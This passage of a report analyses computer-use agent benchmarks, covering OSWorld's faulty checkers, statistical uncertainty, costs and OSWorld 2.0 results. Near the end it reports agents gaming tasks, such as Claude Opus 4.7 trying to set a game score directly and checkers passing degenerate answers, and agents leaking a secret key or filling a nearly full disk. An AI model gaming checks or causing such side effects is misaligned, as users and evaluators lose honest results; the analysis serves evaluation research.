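The $1.46 is the price per attempt, so each completed workflow costs more. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8 per cent and a binary score of 20.3 per cent. If the ratio between n2's two scores were the same, it would complete about 24 per cent of the workflows, at about $6 for each one completed. That is still cheap for work that, according to Epoch AI, takes a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours, but someone would have to find and repair the other 76 per cent.

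### Price and speed

H Company's *Models API* lists prices for Holo4, the successor to Holo3. The Claude prices are those that Yutori (2026) published in January.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Holo4 35B-A3B | $0.30 | $2.00 |
| Holo4 27B | $0.40 | $3.00 |
| Navigator n2 | $0.50 | $4.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $25.00 |

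If Opus 4.5 used as many tokens as n2, with the same discount for stored input, each OSWorld 2.0 task would cost roughly $9 to $15. The real cost difference between the two could be smaller, because strong models often need fewer turns, as Opus 4.8 did compared with Qwen-CUA. Yutori charts the large models' costs per task but doesn't list the amounts.

Better workflows can also make large models much cheaper to use. OpenAI's *Asana cuts model costs 76x in browser tests with GPT-6.1 Sol* reports that the software company Asana redesigned its browser agent, which reduced the estimated model cost to $0.47 a run and made the agent five times faster. The 76-fold saving is larger than any price difference in the table, but this is a customer story about different tasks, so it can't show whether Sol is cheaper than n2.

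There is less evidence on speed. In Yutori's January test, its older browser model n1 took 3.6 seconds per step, compared with 6.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tencent's tuned version of UI-Mate-27B takes 2 to 3 seconds on a server with eight GPUs. Yutori's launch post gives no step time for n2.

### Running on local hardware

Privacy is probably the best reason to choose a small model, because an agent's screenshots can include emails, patient records and bank details. Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have to send those screenshots to an outside service. With Holo3.1 and UI-Mate, everything can stay on the user's own network, but not with n2, which Yutori offers through its own service.

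At 4 bits per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter model takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, compared with about 807 gigabytes for Qwen-CUA's files. According to H Company, Holo3.1 35B runs on an Apple computer with an M3 chip or newer and 36 gigabytes of memory. On DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer, a compressed version takes 3.3 seconds per step and scores about two points lower on OSWorld than the full model.

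To run UI-Mate locally on a Mac, Tencent uses the 9-billion-parameter version, which scored 66.2 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, 10.8 points below the larger one. It takes 10 to 20 seconds per step. The larger model's median workflow on Tencent's office benchmark was 71 turns, which would take 12 to 24 minutes at that speed. Tencent also compresses the local model and shrinks the screenshots, which may lower accuracy further.

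### How far specialised training goes

Tencent reports results for the base model, the specialised model and a large general model on the same tests. OSWorkerBench is Tencent's own benchmark of 100 long office workflows.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | UI-Mate-27B | Claude Opus 4.8 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 52.5% | 77.0% | 83.4% | 79% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 47.1% | 66.2% | 69.3% | 86% |
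| OSWorkerBench, fully correct | 23.3% | 41.0% | 62.0% | 46% |

Specialised training closed most of the small model's gap with Opus 4.8 on short tasks, but less than half of it on long ones. This supports the view that broad reasoning carries over to computer use, especially when an agent has to remember facts and move them between applications. The evidence is stronger because it comes from Tencent, which had an incentive to design a test that suited UI-Mate.

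Specialised skill can also be narrow. SCALECUA's 9-billion-parameter agent scored 68.7 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, beating UI-Mate-9B. On Windows Agent Arena it scored 38.1 per cent, compared with 61.7 for UI-Mate-9B and 37.5 for the Qwen model that both started from. Training on one desktop seems to have helped SCALECUA's agent very little on another, although Tencent's harness may have suited it badly.

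n2 is the main counterexample. If Yutori's figures are right, a model with 27 billion parameters beat Opus 4.8 by about ten points on OSWorld 2.0. Newer general models have since passed it, and Claude Fable 5.1 leads Yutori's list with 77.9 per cent.

General and specialised models are converging. Holo3 and UI-Mate both get their general knowledge from Qwen. H Company's Holo4, presented as a model for "generalist computer-use agents" (Theillard, *Holo4*, 2026), can also write code and call other software. Tencent added computer use to its flagship general model in November (TechNode, *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities*, 2026).

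### Claims without an outside check

Of the scores above 60 per cent for small models, only Holo3's has official confirmation. The August copy of the OSWorld-Verified board predates UI-Mate, n2 and Holo4, and the official OSWorld 2.0 board had not changed since June when Yutori added n2 to its own list. H Company's price page gives Holo4 27B a score of 85.2 per cent "on OSWorld" but doesn't name the edition. The company's claim that Holo3 beats larger models on business software is based on 486 tasks that it wrote, and it also ran many of the rival models itself.

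Yutori lists n2 at 82.6 per cent on MyPCBench and Opus 4.8 at 62.0, but this comparison needs particular caution. Yutori took the Opus figure from the Qwen team, which had allowed only the screen, mouse and keyboard. If n2 used its command line, the 20-point lead partly reflects the extra tools.

Outside evaluators have sometimes scored these companies' models higher than the companies did. Holo3's official score was higher than H Company's own, and Yutori's *What's New* reports that outside evaluators gave its earlier browser model, n1.5, 97.3 per cent on Online-Mind2Web, compared with the 94.5 per cent Yutori had first measured. Both results make the newer claims more believable, but n1.5 worked only in a browser, so its result is weak evidence of how well n2 handles long desktop workflows.

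## OSWorld: what the reported scores measure

Developers of nearly every recent computer-use agent report a score on OSWorld. When the benchmark appeared in April 2024, the best model completed 12.24 per cent of the tasks and people completed 72.36 per cent, according to the *OSWorld* site. In August 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0 per cent without a framework. Agents have clearly improved a great deal, but it is harder to say by how much, because the tasks and their checkers changed over the same period and most of the tasks are short.

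### Repairs to the 2024 tasks

XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before it released them, but users and AI companies still reported about 300 faults over the next 15 months. Many came from websites that had changed or begun to block automated visitors. One task asked for a results file from speedtest.net, which had since removed the option to export one. Other faults came from timing. In one task, the agent must paste a picture at the cursor, which a setup script first moves to the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor was still loading when the script ran, the agent started with the cursor in the wrong place.

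Some checkers rejected correct work. An agent asked to double-space two paragraphs can reasonably include or skip the empty line between them, but the checker accepted only one of these. The developers had also labelled one task impossible, changing the background of the code editor VS Code, although an extension can do it, so agents that found the extension failed while those that gave up passed.

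In the 2025 repair, the team mostly changed the checkers, which now accept several correct answers and ignore small differences in colour or formatting. It replaced some of the websites that blocked agents, and moved the test to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 computers can run at once. The team also began running other developers' agents itself, because groups had been keeping their own versions of the test and some had altered tasks to get higher scores.

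However, OSWorld-Verified has changed since its release in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that another 10 per cent of the instructions had changed since then. If most of those changes fixed tasks that no agent could pass, later models took an easier test. But even if every change had turned a certain failure into a success, the changes would have added only about 10 points, while the official score of Anthropic's models rose by 50 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.

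### When the checker is wrong

Repaired checkers still make mistakes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures to see whether the agents had really failed. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model reviewed the screenshots, thoughts and actions of every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing anyone else's answers. Those 104 included every run on which the models disagreed.

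Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3 per cent) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task and the checker rejected the result. In the other seven the task was impossible as supplied. Ten of the 57 OSWorld runs received wrong verdicts (17.5 per cent). In one OSWorld task, the agent had to give the battery level of a virtual machine that reported no battery.

These rates are rough. With only 57 runs, the true figure for OSWorld could be between about 10 and 29 per cent. The reviewers also disagreed about what counts as success. On the 104 runs they all reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 per cent, depending on the reviewer.

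The rate can't be assumed to hold for newer agents either. Suppose 20 of the 361 tasks are impossible to pass. An agent that scores 45 per cent fails about 199 tasks, and the 20 faulty ones make up a tenth of its failures. An agent that scores 86 per cent fails about 51, and the same 20 tasks make up two fifths. As agents improve, a growing share of their failures may therefore be caused by faulty tasks, and differences between the best agents' scores become less informative. Epoch AI judged that about 10 per cent of the tasks had serious errors. If none of those could be passed, the highest possible score would be about 90 per cent, roughly what the Intelligence-Indeed Agent has reached.

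But some errors make tasks easier. In one task, a spreadsheet is at 260 per cent zoom and the user wants to zoom out "a little bit". Epoch AI found that the checker passes any lower zoom level, so an agent can shrink the sheet to an unreadable 10 per cent and still succeed. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit can't show how often OSWorld passes bad work. *VeriCUA* (2026) covers both wrongly failed and wrongly passed runs. It presents an automatic checker that explores the computer before giving a verdict. Its verdicts differed from the official results on 81 of 814 recorded runs from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena, though the differences alone don't show which checker was right. In live OSWorld runs, VeriCUA passed 28 attempts that the official checker had failed, and the official checker was wrong in about 18 of them.

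Dong and colleagues also sorted the 122 genuine failures by cause. Poor checking of results accounted for 39 per cent, poor planning for 35 per cent, and clicking and other execution errors for only 14 per cent. The low share for execution errors fits the small effect that better clicking had on the task scores of GTA1 and GPT-6 Astra. The most common single fault was repeating an action that had no effect, as when one agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

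### Tasks that need little clicking

OSWorld is also an imperfect test of how well an agent uses a screen. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers went through every task, and the other checked a sample. They concluded that about 15 per cent of the tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30 per cent an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. In one task, the agent has to fill each blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A short script can edit the file directly instead of using the spreadsheet program, and the checker accepts the result.

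The leaderboard separates agents that have a code action from those that don't, but an agent limited to the mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal window and type a program into it. Epoch AI found runs in which Claude Sonnet 4 did this and installed a package for editing spreadsheets. A rise in the score may therefore come from better programming. That hardly matters to a user who only wants the spreadsheet filled in, but it matters a great deal to a company whose software has no files or commands that an agent can reach.

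Most of the tasks are also short, with a median of six basic actions, though about 5 per cent need more than 50. In many tasks, the hard part is working out what the user wants. One instruction is to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was too vague to be fair.

### Similar skills on different tasks

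*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's progress as well as its final result. It has 305 tasks, with about nine subgoals per task that the agent must complete in order. The tasks involve more programs than OSWorld's, and 79 tasks run on less familiar versions of Linux. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the whole run and decides which subgoals the agent completed. A task counts as complete only if the agent completed every feasible subgoal.

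| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 28.9% |

Opus 5's 7.7-point drop shows that it performed fairly well on longer tasks and in unfamiliar programs. The two benchmarks do not share a task set, so the drop does not mean that closer inspection exposed false successes on OSWorld. MiniMax M3, a general model from the Chinese company MiniMax, lost 46 points. Two models with similar OSWorld scores can therefore score very differently on another benchmark.

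Narrow training is one possible reason, since MiniMax M3 completed only 10 per cent of the tasks on unfamiliar versions of Linux. But it also did badly on the standard version, and only 39 per cent of its clicks made progress, compared with 89 per cent for Opus 5. A model that clicked so badly is very unlikely to have completed three quarters of OSWorld, so the harness may have suited it poorly, for instance by using the wrong coordinates.

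The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, adds some error. It agreed with human annotators on 94.1 per cent of subgoals, close to the 95.6 per cent agreement between people. But one wrong verdict can change the result of a task. If errors were independent, the judge would get all nine subgoals right in only about 58 per cent of tasks. Errors probably cluster in a few confusing runs, so the real figure should be higher. The judge shows little sign of favouring its own answers, since it ranked itself below four Claude models.

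The recorded steps also show wasted actions that a final score does not measure. In one successful run, Opus 5 took 59 steps that had nothing to do with the current subgoal.

### How much of a gap is chance

Even perfect checkers would leave some uncertainty, because each benchmark is a small sample of the things people do on computers. If an agent completes a share p of n tasks, the standard error, which measures how far the score would typically vary from one such sample to another, is:

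standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For Fable 5 this is √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 361) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either way, from 82.4 to 89.6 per cent. Opus 5 scored 83.4 per cent, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The standard error of the difference between them is:

√(1.8² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.7 points

Fable 5's lead of 2.6 points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

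This calculation treats the two models as if they had taken different tests. They took the same one, and comparing them task by task uses that fact. Tasks that both models passed or both failed don't help to tell them apart, so only the others count. Fable 5 completed about nine more tasks than Opus 5, which could happen in very different ways:

| Only Fable 5 succeeded | Only Opus 5 succeeded | Chance of so uneven a split between equal models |
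|---|---|---|
| 14 tasks | 5 tasks | About 6% |
| 40 tasks | 31 tasks | About 34% |

The same nine-task lead would be fairly good evidence in the first case and almost none in the second. These splits are invented, but it should be possible to find the real one from the recordings XLANG Lab publishes of its official runs.

Repeated runs reduce another kind of chance, the variation between an agent's attempts at the same task. Yutori's copy of the official board gives a standard deviation of 0.0 for every agent with one run, but only because nobody has measured the variation. Over ten runs, the scores of Agent S3 with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If Fable 5 and Opus 5 vary as much, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points from this cause alone. Averaging five runs of each would reduce that to just under one point and make a lead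 of 2.6 points much more convincing.

More runs measure an agent's performance on these 361 tasks more precisely, but they can't make up for a task set that is small or unrepresentative. They also don't remove differences between harnesses, which can raise the score of an unchanged model, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

### Longer work

OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls (single actions or commands) per task, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld.

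In one task described in the *OSWorld 2.0* paper, the agent must submit an expense claim. It has to read a guide, find the right amounts among untidy receipts, match them to emails and bank records, and find the employee's details in an old report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Because some of the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should also ask the user a question before it submits the form.

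Length makes such a task hard even when every step is easy. If an agent gets 98 per cent of steps right and can't repair its mistakes, its chances of finishing are:

30 steps: 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

318 steps: 0.98³¹⁸ ≈ 0.002

It would finish about half of the short tasks and 0.2 per cent of the long ones. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real agents can repair some mistakes and many of their calls only gather information. With one action per turn, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9 per cent of the tasks, far more than the calculated 0.2 per cent.

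Scores still fall steeply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. On tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, no model exceeded 10 per cent, and on longer ones every model that XLANG Lab plotted scored zero. GPT-5.5 completed about 13 per cent of all tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. The models spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors, which suggests that they often failed to detect them.

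These attempts were also expensive. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the June tests, cost about $72 per task and completed 20.6 per cent of them, so each completed task cost about $350. For GPT-5.5, each completed task cost about $196.

XLANG Lab tried to avoid the faults of the original. It built its own 31 websites, including a bank and an email service, so that changes to real sites can't break the tasks. Two people completed each task independently, and the team also had strong agents attempt the tasks to expose loopholes. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model supplies 11.5 per cent of the total score by judging questions such as whether an email suits the situation. But there are only 108 tasks, so chance affects scores more than on the original. Opus 4.8's binary score has a standard error of 3.9 points.

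### Comparing results on OSWorld 2.0

The developers of the leading models have since reported much higher scores, but under different conditions. The June results below come from the OSWorld 2.0 paper. The next three rows come from Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, and the rest come from Steel.dev, whose leaderboard notes how each developer ran the test. The grader is the language model that judges what programs can't check. A dash means neither the leaderboards nor the paper give the detail.

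| Model | Run by | Release | Tasks | Grader | Steps | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | June | All | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | June | All | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | XLANG Lab | June | All | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 2.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | – | – | – | 500 | 27.3% | 62.7% |
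| Claude Opus 5, lower result | Snorkel AI | – | – | – | 500 | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | – | – | – | – | 500 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August | Modified | Claude Opus 4.8 | 500 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August | Offline | – | – | – | 72.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | August | Offline | Official evaluator | 500 | – | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | – | – | – | – | 19.4% | 52.3% |

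Fable 5.1's partial score is 5.3 points higher than Astra's, but this doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is the better agent, because the two companies ran the benchmark differently. Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading. OpenAI left out the tasks that need the internet and reported Astra's best result across reasoning settings. Each company also used its own harness. Any of these differences could raise or lower a score by a few points.

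Claude Opus 5 has results under both sets of conditions, so it can be used to compare the two scores. On the August release, Anthropic's figures give 75.4 per cent for Opus 5 and 77.9 for Fable 5.1, according to the software company Vellum. On the offline tasks, OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 70.2 per cent and Astra at 72.6. Opus 5 therefore trails Fable 5.1 by 2.5 points and Astra by 2.4, so the two newer models look about equally good. This comparison is rough because both leads are small and each company had more reason to tune its harness for its own new model than for Opus 5.

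The partial scores for Opus 5 range from 68.3 to 77.7 per cent, even excluding runs at lower reasoning settings. That range is wider than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra, and it shows that a list mixing releases can mislead readers about progress. Yutori lists Fable 5.1 at 77.9 per cent and Opus 5 at 70.6, an apparent lead of more than seven points. In Anthropic's comparison on the August release, the lead was only 2.5 points.

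Google reports the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three will average 1.7 points more than a typical run. The reported 3.4-point gap between Argon and Astra may therefore be slightly too small, although Astra's figure is also the best of several settings.

The choice between binary and partial scores can also change how agents rank. Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because partial scores separate them better. Simular's agent, Sai, has a partial score of 73.0 per cent and a binary score of 28.3 per cent, which puts it ahead of Opus 5's lower result on partial credit but behind it on finished workflows. An expense claim that is three quarters complete may be useful to someone who can easily find what is missing, but it may be worse than no claim if the agent has already submitted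 it.

### Do the scores overstate what agents can do?

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) criticises the older benchmarks mainly because their tasks are too tidy, with mostly static screens and few possible actions. It also cites WebGames, a set of simple browser challenges that test reaction time and mouse control. People complete more than 95 per cent of them, and models do far worse. Steelman Labs sells a rival approach, in which a separate model handles fast mouse movements, so it has an interest in concluding that computer use is unsolved.

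Steelman Labs also complains that agents avoid the interface. In a hotel task on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the internal address that receives reservations and sent one there. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried the same method to set its game score to 150 instead of playing.

A person who wants a hotel room may not care how the agent booked it, although a direct request can skip warnings and checks that the page would have shown, and a real hotel site may block it. An agent that edits a game's score is cheating. Steelman Labs' claim that agents bypassed the interface in most tasks fits some models better than others. The OSWorld 2.0 paper reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its effort on code, files and direct requests, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37 per cent on these and about the same share on using the screen.

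The new benchmark is still more predictable than ordinary work in some ways. XLANG Lab's websites don't block agents or suddenly change their layout. This makes the test repeatable but removes some of the problems that broke the original tasks. The score also leaves out some kinds of harm, which separate safety checks record. In one task, an agent successfully uploaded a software project along with a file containing a secret access key. Another agent filled the computer's disk with audio files even though it had seen that the disk was almost full.

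Scores have risen quickly, however. In June the best model fully completed 20.6 per cent of the workflows. Snorkel AI now lists Opus 5 at 44.33 per cent, more than twice as many. If that comparison is fair, the sceptics' evidence was out of date within months.

The comparison is probably not entirely fair. Snorkel AI lists a second result of 31.43 per cent for the same model at the same reasoning setting, and doesn't give the release for either result. Opus 5 also has two results at each of the four lower settings, which differ by 3 to 8 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such large and frequent differences, so the tasks, the grading or the harness probably changed between the two sets of runs.

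The number of tasks may also have changed. A score of 44.33 per cent is impossible in a single run of 108 tasks, because 47 successes would give 43.5 per cent and 48 would give 44.4. With 108 tasks or fewer, only 43 successes out of 97 rounds to 44.33 per cent. The lower result fits 33 out of 105. Leaving out the missing tasks is reasonable if they failed to start. But if the agent ran out of time or crashed on them, they should count as failures, and the scores would fall to 39.8 and 30.6 per cent.

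Even so, the gains look real. The lower score for Opus 5 is still about 50 per cent higher than the best result from June, and Anthropic's own figure of 39.6 per cent is close to the higher score after adjustment. Cheaper models improved too. MiniMax M3 completed 4.6 per cent of the workflows in June, and Snorkel AI lists the model's successor, M3.1 Flash, at 26.85 per cent. Changes to the benchmark are unlikely to explain a sixfold rise. The low scores from June are therefore a poor guide to what the newest agents can do, though even these agents leave more than half of the workflows unfinished.

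### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a second benchmark, which can be used to check whether these gains extend beyond OSWorld. Its 1,490 tasks cover 55 fields, from architecture to finance, and were built with more than 250 experts. Most of the experts' contributions are projects they had already completed at work. In one task, the agent has to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out frame by frame and matching the colours.

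Computer use has a broader meaning here than in OSWorld. Agents can write code, run commands and call other software as well as operate the screen, and only 34 per cent of the public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool. A high score therefore reflects an agent's ability to do professional work more than its skill at operating the screen. The agents are usually coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with screen control added. Sun and colleagues released only 150 tasks and plan to replace them regularly, to prevent developers from training on the whole test, which is possible with OSWorld.

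In the first results, from June, agents fully completed an average of less than 1 per cent of the tasks in the hardest group. Codex with GPT-5.5, the strongest combination, completed under half of the easiest group. It scored 23.8 per cent across the groups, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, and Claude Fable 5 scored 22.8 per cent on the tasks it answered itself. The best result Steelman Labs could find in July was 26.2 per cent.

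Snorkel AI now lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9 and Alibaba's Qwen 4 at 46.7. These scores are for version 1.1 of the benchmark, so some of the increase may come from changes to the tasks. But the rise is large and resembles the one on OSWorld 2.0, which makes it less likely that developers have just learned to do well on a single test. The order of the top three means very little, because they are less than a point apart and each score has a standard error of about 4 points if it comes from about 150 tasks.

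The checkers are a bigger problem. *Veritas* (2026) audited 82 of the tasks and found that the checkers for 27 of them accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In one task, the agent has to assign transactions to customers, but the checker gives full marks if every transaction goes to "unknown customer". Another checker looks for certain phrases in the code for a medical analysis and accepts them even in a line that the program never runs. Of the 158 faults that remained after review, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made one too strict. The pass rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, but the audit doesn't show how often agents benefited from lenient checkers. An agent that does the task correctly would pass anyway, so measuring the effect would require rescoring the recorded runs with corrected checkers.
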